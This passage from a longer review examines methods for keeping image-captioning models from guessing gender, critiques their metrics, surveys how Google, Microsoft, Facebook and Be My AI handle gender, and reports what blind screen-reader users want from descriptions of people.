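Training on gender-neutral captions barely reduced performance on ordinary images and improved it on images of unusual settings, even when gender words were left out of the scoring. This suggests that gendered words in the training captions had been making the rest of the sentence worse. The set of images with unusual settings is small, though, with 113 women and 69 men.

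Bhargava's conclusion that the final captions have no gender bias is too strong. The captioning model still receives the whole photograph, including the person, so it can learn to describe women by their clothes and men by their actions without using a gendered word. A leakage test such as LIC would have checked for this.

The classifier, which looks only at the person, also had mixed results. Among captions that mentioned a person, the ordinary model described 25% of the women as men and 5% of the men as women. With the classifier, these rates were 12% and 6%. But when most annotators had used neutral words, the classifier still chose a gender for 53% of the images, compared with 56% for the ordinary model. Bhargava suggests that the classifier had too few unclear images to learn from (2,819 of about 24,700) and that some of their labels were wrong.

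Amend, Wazzan and Souvenir tested gender-neutral training data for image captioning in *Evaluating Gender-Neutral Training Data for Automated Image Captioning* (2021). Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues cited that work as evidence that the approach might be viable, and applied it to more general models in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023). They gave LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP one extra round of training, gradually raising the share of neutral captions from 15% to 100% because they feared that switching all at once would make the models forget what they had learned.

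The extra training made one model, a version of LXMERT, use neutral words more often. When Cabello and colleagues hid the gendered words in captions and had the model fill the gaps, it used neutral words about 37% of the time, up from 20% before the extra training. They counted a neutral word as correct whatever the image showed, so the model's near-perfect scores on this test don't show that it used neutral words for the images where gender was unclear.

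They then trained the models for other tasks, such as answering questions about images, but didn't test captioning. On one question-answering test and in image search, neutral training mostly narrowed the gaps in accuracy between images of men, women and people of no stated gender. It had no consistent effect on bias amplification. BLIP's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every task, but the accuracy of one version of ALBEF fell from 82.4% to 52.3% on a visual reasoning test, and fifteen attempts with different random starting points didn't fix it.

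The result on bias amplification is discouraging for captioning. If the effect of neutral text doesn't carry over to later tasks, a model that is then trained on COCO's original captions may go back to guessing gender.

In *Think Before You Act*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) use neutral text as an intermediate step. One model writes a long description of the image with its gender information obscured, and a second model writes the caption from the image and that description. The method had a gender error rate of 3.4% on COCO, and the paper lists rates of 3.9% to 5.7% for nine captioning models whose captions were edited by LIBRA. The method's caption quality was close to that of the best of the nine. But the test set had no images labelled "neutral", so the experiment can't show whether the method uses "person" when it should.

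### How BioPro edits a finished model

Developers can make a finished model's captions more neutral without retraining it. *Masking Latent Gender Knowledge for Debiasing Image Captioning* (2024) describes a mask that makes a captioning model replace more than 99% of its gendered words with neutral ones. A developer can switch the mask off, but while it is on, it removes gendered words from captions of clear and unclear images alike.

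In *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, Jung, Jang and Wang (2024) present a subtler edit called SFID. They train a classifier to predict gender from a model's internal numbers and pick out the 50 numbers the classifier relies on most. They replace those 50 with average values from examples on which the classifier was unsure. This edit also applies to every image.

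*BioPro*, first released in December 2025, treats images differently depending on how strongly the model's internal representation expresses gender. This representation is a long list of numbers, or vector, that combines the image with the user's request. The method has five steps:

1. Take 5,000 pairs of generated images that are alike except for the person's gender. They come from the collection of matched images that Howard and colleagues used.
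2. Subtract the vector for the woman's image from the vector for the man's. Whatever the two images share, such as the room or the clothes, should mostly cancel out.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. The main experiment appears to use two directions.
4. Measure how far images with known labels extend along the first direction. Images with a clear gender tend to extend further, so a threshold can roughly separate them from unclear ones.
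5. For a new image, remove the gender directions from the vector if it falls below the threshold, and otherwise leave it alone. The model then writes its caption as usual.

If u₁ and u₂ are the two directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other, the removal in step 5 is

new vector = v − (v · u₁) u₁ − (v · u₂) u₂

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which gives the amount of v along each direction. For example, suppose v is (5, 0) and the only gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of v along that direction is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from v leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has nothing along the gender direction.

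In one of the paper's examples, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 describes "a young man" in a red hat on a skateboard, and the edited model describes "a person" in the same hat. The description of a woman with a cup and a phone stays the same. The edit also removes "young" from the first caption, a small sign that the gender directions may encode more than gender. The paper acknowledges that a method like this can't always separate gender from other features.

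The paper calls the method "training-free", and it does leave the model's weights unchanged. But the threshold depends on thousands of labelled COCO images, which come from the same collection as the test images. A developer working with a different kind of photograph might need new labels and a new threshold.

### The combined score

Dora Zhao and colleagues hired people to look at COCO images and label the gender of the person shown. In the dataset, 3,410 images are labelled "unsure", for example because the person is partly hidden or facing away, and 10,780 have a clear label. The method was set up on half of each group and tested on the other half.

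To avoid rewarding a model that always writes "person", *BioPro* measures how often captions contain a gendered word, separately for the two groups:

score = √[ (rate on unclear images)² + (change in rate on clear images)² ]

A lower score is better. In an invented example, a model uses gendered words for 0.50 of the unclear images and 0.90 of the clear ones. Before any edit, the rate for clear images has not changed, so the score is 0.50. An edit then cuts the rate for unclear images to 0.10 but also lowers the rate for clear images to 0.85. The score falls to √(0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.11. If the edit had made the model use "person" for everyone, the score would have been 0.90, which is worse than with no edit.

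However, the score doesn't measure whether a gendered word is correct. A model could call every woman in the clear images "a man" without losing points. It would even lose points for changing a wrong "man" to "person", because that lowers the rate of gendered words on clear images. The score therefore needs to be reported with an ordinary gender error rate.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 and a later version, LLaVA-NeXT. All figures are percentages except the score, which is on the same scale. The two instructions are different wordings of a request not to give a person a gender when the image is ambiguous.

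| Method | LLaVA-1.5: unclear | LLaVA-1.5: clear | LLaVA-1.5: score | LLaVA-NeXT: unclear | LLaVA-NeXT: clear | LLaVA-NeXT: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2 | 80.3 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 72.6 | 15.9 |
| Instruction 1 | 21.8 | 61.8 | 28.6 | 8.3 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Instruction 2 | 16.3 | 54.9 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 93.4 | 72.1 |
| SFID | 35.5 | 79.7 | 35.5 | 16.3 | 73.4 | 16.4 |
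| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 25.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 | 14.9 |
| BioPro on every image | 20.3 | 61.9 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 55.5 | 20.5 |

BioPro has the best score for both models. On LLaVA-1.5 it clearly improves on the first instruction, guessing gender almost as rarely and using gendered words 7 percentage points more often on clear images. The last row shows that much of that advantage comes from choosing which images to edit. METEOR and CLIPScore barely changed, so the captions seem about as good as before.

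For LLaVA-NeXT the improvement is tiny, from 15.9 to 14.9. There are also more clear images than unclear ones, which the percentages don't show. In the test half, BioPro removed gendered words from roughly 60 LLaVA-NeXT captions of unclear images and 460 of clear ones. For LLaVA-1.5 the figures are about 225 and 620. So BioPro is selective only in a relative sense, because most of the captions it changes describe images that annotators found clear. Some of the words removed from those captions may have been wrong, but the published results don't show how many.

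Instructing the model is better at preventing guesses. On LLaVA-NeXT, the second instruction cut the rate on unclear images by more than half, but it also removed nearly half of the gendered words from captions of clear ones. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use, but the score always gives equal weight to its terms for unclear and clear images. If the squared term for unclear images counted twice, the second instruction would narrowly beat BioPro on LLaVA-1.5.

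These are also small models from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models may follow such an instruction more precisely, or do better with a few example captions in the prompt, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone concludes that an internal edit is necessary.

In the table, LIBRA's editor nearly doubled the rate of gendered captions on unclear images for LLaVA-1.5 and more than quadrupled it for LLaVA-NeXT. The editor had learned to reproduce COCO's human captions, including the annotators' guesses. A remedy that lowers gender errors and LIC can therefore make unsupported gender words much more common.

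BioPro's threshold formula includes a weight that should protect captions of clear images more as it increases. In the published results, however, increasing the weight removed more gendered words from those captions. Either the formula or the description of the setting may be wrong, and this needs checking before a developer uses the weight to adjust the balance.

### Changing the odds as the model writes

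*Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models* (Jung, Chai and Wang, 2026) describes a method that intervenes later, when the model is choosing words. A model computes each word's probability from a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. The method adjusts the logits of gender-related words.

It needs two small classifiers. One estimates gender from the image, and the other from the text written so far. Both give a number between −1 and 1, with values near zero meaning "unsure". Each word in the vocabulary also has a fixed number for how strongly it suggests a gender. When the model is about to write a word that suggests a gender strongly enough, the method applies this rule to the whole vocabulary:

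new logit = old logit − strength × (text's gender − image's gender) × word's gender

In this invented example, positive numbers mean "male" and the strength is 2. The logits are 3.0 for "man", 2.4 for "person" and 1.0 for "woman", so the model is about to write "man". The text scores 0.9 with that word added. The gender values of "man", "person" and "woman" are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, respectively.

If the image classifier gives −0.8, indicating fairly high confidence that the person is a woman, the gap is 1.7. "Man" falls by 1.7 to 1.3, "woman" rises to 2.7, and the model writes "woman". If the classifier gives 0 because the image doesn't clearly indicate gender, the gap is 0.9. "Man" falls to 2.1, "woman" rises to 1.9, and the model writes "person", which has the highest score at 2.4.

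This version is called alignment. A second version, neutralization, does not use the image classifier and lowers the logits of both male and female words. With the same numbers, it would also produce "person".

Jung and colleagues compare the two versions with several earlier methods, including SFID and VDD, another method from 2024. VDD also runs the model on a blank or meaningless image and subtracts the resulting logits to weaken tendencies that don't depend on the picture. In each cell below, the first number is the overall gender error rate and the second is the gap between the error rates for men and women, both in percent. CLIP-CAP and BLIP wrote captions for COCO images, and the other two models wrote detailed descriptions of 15,623 photographs from the FACET dataset.

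| Model | Original | SFID | VDD | Alignment | Neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-CAP | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.25 / 1.41 | 2.14 / 1.65 | 1.97 / 1.19 | 1.99 / 1.34 |
| BLIP | 1.38 / 2.11 | 0.77 / 1.45 | 1.15 / 1.70 | 1.37 / 1.86 | 0.91 / 1.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.14 / 3.07 | 6.10 / 2.97 | 5.73 / 2.02 | 6.03 / 2.86 | 5.78 / 1.25 |
| PaliGemma | 4.44 / 3.51 | 4.45 / 1.03 | 4.69 / 2.29 | 4.50 / 2.55 | 3.31 / 1.06 |

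The new method's clearest advantage over the 2024 methods is caption quality. SFID lowered CLIP-CAP's METEOR score from 34.5 to 32.1 and VDD lowered it to 33.9, while alignment and neutralization kept it at 34.4 and 34.5. The comparison is fair to neutral captions because it scores each caption against both the original reference and a neutral version, then uses the higher score. The adjustment adds about 1% to the running time, while VDD doubles it.

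The evidence on gender errors is weaker. SFID made the fewest errors on BLIP, and VDD was about level with neutralization on LLaVA-1.5. Many of the differences are within the margins of error. Alignment, the version meant to correct the gender word, hardly changed the overall error rate of any of the four models.

Neutralization did better, but neutral words don't count as errors in this measure. With a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, neutralization reduced the error rate from 2.08% to 0.01%. A model that avoided gendered words altogether would score about the same, and Jung and colleagues don't report how many gendered words were left. In a separate test on PaliGemma, a very high strength cut the number of errors from 695 to 30, which they attribute to the model being forced towards neutral words.

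The captioning test also appears to use only the 10,780 COCO images with clear labels. It therefore can't show whether the method reserves neutral wording for unclear images, which BioPro's test was designed to measure. These results aren't enough to rank the two methods.

Jung and colleagues report that prompting failed even on Qwen2.5-VL, where it raised the error rate to 3.43%. But their prompt stated that the person was male or female, based on the image classifier's output, and would have done so even if the classifier's confidence was only 51%. This is very different from asking a model to be careful, which worked fairly well in BioPro's test.

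Changing one word can also change the rest of the description. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a woman in traditional Indian clothes dancing on a stage. With the gender adjustment, it first described a group of people enjoying a festival outdoors, then mentioned "a beautiful Indian dancer". The adjustment removed the gendered noun but also changed the scene. BioPro could have a similar effect, since its edited model also writes one word at a time.

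The same technique can correct other stereotypes if someone trains a suitable classifier. When Jung and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 whether people were doctors or nurses, it called 94% of the female doctors nurses. An adjustment based on a classifier for the two professions lowered this to 21%. A captioning system would need such a classifier for every attribute it corrected, which is impractical with an open vocabulary.

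### Who decides that gender is clear?

All these methods need a way to separate clear images from unclear ones, or at least a label to check the result against. They define "unclear" differently, so the same photograph could be clear under one rule and unclear under another. For Bhargava, an image is unclear if at least four of the five people who captioned it used neutral words. Cabello and colleagues also count images as unclear when there is no majority for either gender. BioPro uses annotators who could answer "unsure", and adaptive logit adjustment uses a classifier's confidence.

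An example from Jung and colleagues shows how strange it can be to treat a gender label as clear. CLIP-CAP described "a baby holding a stuffed animal in his arms". Because the label was "female", Jung and colleagues present the change to "her arms" as a correction. Bhargava points out that a baby's looks reveal little about its gender, so both pronouns may be guesses. The neutral version, "in it's arms", avoids the guess but is ungrammatical and calls the baby "it".

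Annotators can also be confident and still disagree. One of Bhargava's examples shows a person in a wetsuit walking a dog on a beach. Two annotators wrote "woman" or "lady", two wrote "man", and one wrote "person". A rule based on agreement would treat this image as unclear, but Bhargava considers the person obviously female, which would make the two "man" captions wrong.

Having more viewers check the labels doesn't solve this. The people who checked labels for Tang and colleagues confirmed most of them, which is good evidence that viewers agree with each other but not that the people in the photographs would agree with them.

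The same limit applies to classifiers. Jung and colleagues argue that their classifiers are safe because they are usually uncertain when they are wrong. On a set of face photographs, the classifier for LLaVA-1.5 was right 96.4% of the time, and 78% of its mistakes were ambiguous cases. It therefore contradicted the label without being uncertain for about eight faces in every 1,000. The classifier for PaliGemma did so for about 11 or 12. These figures count only disagreements with the dataset's labels.

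If every annotator takes a woman for a man, her image counts as a "clear" picture of a man. BioPro is designed to leave "man" in her caption, and its score counts this as preserving gender faithfully. Alignment may change a correct "woman" to "man", and the error rate would count this as an improvement. These methods offer no protection when annotators agree on the wrong gender, though they may sometimes help people whose looks go against a stereotype. Annotators disagree about those people more often, so their images are more likely to count as unclear.

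The methods are easier to defend if they aim only to avoid gendered words when viewers can't see enough of a person to agree on their gender. Annotators could then record whether the face and body are visible, without naming a gender. Addressing misgendering as well would require photographs of people who had stated their own gender and agreed to take part. Researchers could use these to measure how often confident labels are wrong, but a model given only the photograph still couldn't identify the wrong ones.

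## Products that leave gender out, and what blind users want

A company can avoid deciding when gender is clear by never stating it. Google did this with Cloud Vision, a service that developers use to label images. In February 2020, The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* reported that Google was replacing the labels "man" and "woman" with "person". Google told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance".

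Cloud Vision sorts images into predefined categories, so Google only had to delete two of them to remove gender. Gender is harder to remove from sentences, and companies whose products describe whole scenes have settled on different rules.

### What the products do

Microsoft sells captioning through its Azure cloud service. The captions use "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, but developers can turn on a setting that replaces these words with "person". Retkowsky (2023), in *Image Analysis with Azure Computer Vision 4.0 Captioning and Dense Captioning*, called the setting new in March 2023. Microsoft's documentation still listed it in May 2026, along with the gendered default. Microsoft's *Overview*, a guide to writing alt text with the service, recommends the version with this setting because captions occasionally call a "male-identifying person" a "woman" or an adult woman a "girl".

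The setting doesn't remove every gendered word. In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a customer using the name mm reported getting "a person with her eyes closed". This suggests that the service swaps a few words in a finished caption, which would leave any stereotypes in the rest of the sentence unchanged. This is only one report, though, and Microsoft may have fixed the pronouns since.

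Facebook keeps gender words out of its automatic alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind people. Facebook launched the feature in 2016 but didn't publish its rules for describing people, so Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) pieced them together in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* from the company's research paper, blog posts and press coverage.

To choose what its automatic alt text could mention, Facebook had annotators pick out the prominent things in a random sample of photographs and took the 200 most frequent. It then removed 103 of them, including gender words, vague adjectives such as "young", and things that an algorithm has trouble learning. The system mentions one of the remaining things only if it is at least about 80% confident, or 98% for a few sensitive ones. The alt text begins "Image may contain" and then lists those things. "Beard"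 and "jewelry" stayed on the list, so readers still get hints about gender. In January 2021 Facebook expanded the list to 1,200 items without announcing any change to the rule on gender.

Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, officially released Be My AI in September 2023. Be My AI uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models to describe a photograph and answer questions about it. The evidence on how it handles gender comes from its users rather than from a written rule. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 visually impaired users and analysed 50 of the app's descriptions. They found that Be My AI helped people learn about the identities of those around them but sometimes got a person's age or gender wrong.

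Tests are also the best guide to how general assistants handle gender. Villalba-Osés and colleagues found that Copilot left gender out far more often than GPT-4o or Grok, so there doesn't appear to be an industry standard.

Microsoft's written rule is the only one supported by a source from 2026. Hanley and colleagues describe Google's and Facebook's rules as of 2021, when Amazon's Rekognition service still labelled faces male or female. Google, Facebook or Amazon could have changed its practice since then.

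### The case for "person"

Facebook's researchers gave two main reasons for leaving gender out. They considered gender "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph can show. They also worried that readers who couldn't see that a description was wrong might make an embarrassing comment about a friend's picture.

Transgender and non-binary people are most at risk of harm when a system guesses gender. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes a 2019 study in which researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder tested commercial services that assign gender to faces. They used more than 2,000 Instagram pictures found through hashtags such as #transman and #nonbinary. The services were wrong about trans men around 30% of the time and about non-binary people every time, because they could answer only "male" or "female". The hashtags are imperfect labels, since anyone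 can put one on a picture, but they are closer to people's own statements than the annotators' guesses in COCO. The error rates are for face classifiers from 2019 and can't be applied to today's captions.

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen-reader users about their experiences of such mistakes. All were Black, Indigenous, people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said that misrepresentation had affected them badly, compared with four of the 17 participants who were Black, Indigenous or people of colour. (Three people belonged to both groups.) One participant, Aqua, had worked hard to teach others to write image descriptions, and found it "pretty painful" when people used a description to misgender them.

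People made most of those mistakes, but some participants had also tried Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that sometimes guesses age and gender. Several treated it as a party game. Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, took pictures of themselves out of curiosity, and the app sometimes described them as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Others found the app's two-gender system frustrating. Tracey feared having to correct a wrong gender after every upload to Facebook, and called this "one more microaggression" from technology that is supposed to help.

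Wang and colleagues' category of denying self-identification includes even correct guesses about gender. The people Bennett and colleagues interviewed mostly took a less strict view.

### What screen-reader users asked for

Blind people have complained about Facebook's cautious descriptions for years. Hanley and colleagues quote the accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet, who called them "famously useless in the blind community". An artist ran Facebook's description feature on a photograph of President Kennedy's car moments before the assassination and got "Ten people, car". In *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024), a visually impaired user contrasts Facebook's "picture of five people" with a description from Be My AI that mentions a skier on a mountain and a ski lift.

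These complaints are about vagueness in general, and adding "man" to "Ten people, car" would barely have improved the description. Bennett and colleagues asked about gender directly, so their interviews are better evidence on it.

Of the 25 participants, 14 were totally blind, and all but one were between 20 and 42. Seven participants were cisgender men and seven were cisgender women, meaning their gender matches the one assigned at birth. The others included five non-binary people and three trans men. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered how participants describe themselves, what they want to know about others, and what they think of AI-written descriptions.

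The participants wanted to know more about other people's appearance than descriptions usually tell them. Eleven often wondered what people looked like, and nearly all of the eleven were embarrassed to ask. Tracey said that if sighted people get clues from a photo, "we should be given comparable information".

The most common reason, given by 19 participants, was to follow conversations about identity. A man called Blue argued online with an activist who told him he was talking to her like a typical man. He hadn't known she was a woman. Sophie, who is Indian, learned that a coworker was Black only from a remark about pay, and thought they might have talked about identity earlier if she had known. About half the participants wanted to find people like themselves in a group, and about half wanted to know who appears in films and advertisements. Ten wanted help finding particular perspectives,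 such as a book by an author from a certain background.

Several participants worried that mentioning gender and race in every caption would give appearance more weight than a sighted person gives it at a glance. Of the 22 participants who regularly posted photographs, only three routinely mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities to people who knew them, and even they didn't do it every time. Most assumed that their friends already knew.

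Participants' preferences for describing someone depended mainly on whether the describer could find out how that person identifies. If so, they wanted the description to use the person's own words, and they accepted the gender on a social media profile as a substitute for asking. Otherwise, 24 of the 25 preferred visible details to identity labels, with clothes, accessories and hairstyle in place of gender, and skin tone in place of race. Some participants disliked using skin tone because they thought "light" and "dark" could feed prejudice within communities of colour, and Hoang asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour.

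Some participants supported guessing. A few transgender and non-binary participants wanted describers to assume their gender correctly, because that would affirm it. Two participants thought a sighted describer who makes an assumption should share it, since leaving it out keeps information from blind people. Describers can't satisfy the first group without risking an insult, because they can't be sure a guess will be right.

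Participants were more divided about AI. Six wanted companies to release AI descriptions of people's appearance despite the bias. Parker, who seems to have been one of them, said, "I favor something rather than nothing." Nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with the problems, and ten doubted that AI should describe people's appearance at all. But 24 agreed that such descriptions should stick to appearance, and 24 agreed that people should be able to control how a system describes them and opt out of the analysis.

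Bennett and colleagues recruited partly through leaders of activist groups, so participants were probably more comfortable discussing identity, and more aware of AI bias, than most blind people. None of the participants were white and cisgender. Other blind users may be happier with a plain gender word. Hanley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind people wanted to know the gender, race and physical appearance of people in social media pictures. Bennett and colleagues also did their interviews before Be My AI existed, when participants were imagining descriptions that no product could yet write.

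### Newer studies

In the interviews with Be My AI users, participants dealt with the app's mistakes by relying on their memory of a place, on sounds or on their own judgment, or by asking a sighted person. Those strategies work better for checking where a chair is than for checking a stranger's gender in an online photograph, because the user can't hear the person's voice and may have nobody to ask.

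Sighted people may not be a good guide to what descriptions should contain. In *Accessibility of Profile Pictures*, Mott, Tang and Cutrell (2023) found that the alt text sighted people would write for profile pictures doesn't always match what screen-reader users want to know. This matters for captioning systems because they learn mainly from text that sighted people wrote.

In October 2026, *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users long answers instead of the information they needed. The study appears to be *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which was presented that spring. Eleven blind people practised ways of steering the app, such as asking for less detail, and then used it at home for ten days. Across 418 interactions, the answers were typically ten times as long as what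 users had typed or said.

The study is about control over answers and doesn't cover how the app should describe people. It does mention that Be My AI couldn't save a user's preferences. Someone who always wanted to know a stranger's apparent gender, or never did, would therefore have had to say so every time.

### Why museums reached different rules

Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook's rules with those of two museums that write alt text by hand: Cooper Hewitt, a Smithsonian design museum in New York, and the Museum of Contemporary Art (MCA) in Chicago. The table gives the rules as of 2021.

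| | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt | MCA Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Never stated | Stated if "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | Stated if "clearly evident and verifiable" |
| Race | Possibly stated, at very high confidence | Skin tone if visible; ethnicity if known and verified | Skin tone if visible; race if "obvious and known" |
| Age | "Baby" and "child", but not "young" | Stated, from "baby" to "older person" | Stated, from "baby" to "older person" |
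| Disability | No public rule | Visible physical disabilities described | No rule |

The museums' rules on gender look similar but can give opposite results. In Chicago, someone describing a photograph of a stranger has to write "person" because they can't verify the stranger's gender. At Cooper Hewitt, they can write "woman" if the stranger is clearly presenting as one. Cooper Hewitt also tells its describers not to assume gender, yet its sample descriptions use gender words throughout.

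Cooper Hewitt's rules are based on the principle that blind visitors should get whatever sighted visitors can see. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, separates what people see from what they infer. He would describe a person's skin colour but not their ethnicity. By that logic, gender is usually an inference too, so Chicago's rule is the more consistent of the two.

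The museum's approach differs from Facebook's partly for practical reasons. Facebook users uploaded about 350 million images a day, while the Chicago museum's whole collection had about 2,500 pieces. Museum staff have time to look up how an artist's subject identified, and a person writing a description can notice when they are unsure. Facebook also has to consider that its users may be in the photographs, which is seldom true of museum visitors.

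Hanley and colleagues think automation is only part of the explanation, since a curator can misgender someone as easily as a program can. A program can also attach a confidence level to its output, but when Facebook tried this for each item in its alt text, users found it "cumbersome and hard to interpret".

They argue that companies need to consider three kinds of doubt separately: whether the system is accurate, whether a picture can settle the category at all, and whether true information is relevant and welcome in context. Their example is a wheelchair. A system can recognise one reliably, and there is little dispute about what counts as one, but mentioning it in every picture could still draw unwanted attention to someone's disability.

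Gender is harder because all three doubts apply. Facebook's 98% threshold deals only with the first, so meeting it would be a poor reason to start allowing gender words. A system could agree with annotators 98% of the time and still be wrong about most of the non-binary people it described.

### Four descriptions of one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows someone with long hair and a dark suit pointing at a chart in front of colleagues. Their face is clearly visible, and most viewers would assume they are a woman.

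| Description | What the reader learns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman points at a chart" | The gender most viewers would assume | The person may be a man or non-binary, and the reader can't tell that the word is a guess |
| "A person points at a chart" | What is happening | The reader misses clues that sighted people have |
| "A person with long hair in a suit points at a chart" | Some of those clues | The reader may draw the wrong conclusion from the few details given |
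| "Alex, who is non-binary, presents the sales figures" (after asking Alex) | How Alex wants to be described | Often nobody can ask, and the answer may be too private for some readers |

"A woman" is the shortest way to convey what a sighted viewer would probably think. Methods that make captions neutral only when the image is unclear would keep this wording, since Alex is clearly visible. If Alex is non-binary, the caption would still misgender them.

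"A person" avoids that mistake, but readers may make their own assumptions about who the person is. Some of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed described their own appearance before giving talks because they felt that audiences otherwise assume a speaker is white, cisgender and nondisabled. A reader interested in who gets to present at this company would learn nothing from "a person", and if every caption used the phrase, the reader couldn't distinguish a company where only men present from any other.

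The third description is closest to what 24 of the 25 participants wanted for strangers, and a captioning system mostly handles cases where it can't verify gender. It lets blind readers draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do. Hanley and colleagues support the idea but point out that the company still chooses the clues. A caption gives only two or three of the dozens of clues a sighted person takes in at once, so the reader may read too much into each. In their example, "person" with "red nail polish" could suggest a woman much more strongly than the whole picture would. In the third description, "long hair" may suggest a woman and "suit" a man.

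Stereotypes can also determine which details a system mentions. For example, the models that Huang and colleagues tested tended to mention different clothes and hairstyles for women and men. If a system mentions hair mainly when it has classified someone as a woman, "a person with long hair" still reveals that guess. The verb can reveal it too. If the system would have written "a man presents sales figures" but "a woman smiles beside a chart", changing both subjects to "a person" still leaves out the woman's presentation. A developer can check for this by testing whether the system mentions hair, clothes and smiles equally often for everyone in a set of matched images.

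Only asking the person can settle their gender. This may be easy for a photograph on someone's own profile, but it is impossible for most news photographs, old pictures and strangers in the background. People's identities also change, and some of the participants who hadn't come out publicly wanted to choose who could read which description. Hanley and colleagues consider having a platform recognise a face and copy the gender from that person's profile. They object that people would have to accept facial recognition to avoid a wrong description, when they may not want either.

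A system can give different readers different descriptions. Cooper Hewitt writes a short and a long version for its images, and Facebook began letting users expand its alt text in 2021. For this picture, the short version could be "a person points at a chart", and the long one could add the hair and suit. Both could include Alex's own words if Alex has supplied them. If a reader then asks whether the person is a man or a woman, the system could answer, for example, that many people would assume a woman but the picture isn't enough to tell. Facebook's users disliked having a confidence level on every item, but this reader would hear about the uncertainty only after asking. Saved preferences would make this less tiresome, because a fair description of someone's appearance takes more words than "woman", and users of Be My AI already have to listen to a great deal.
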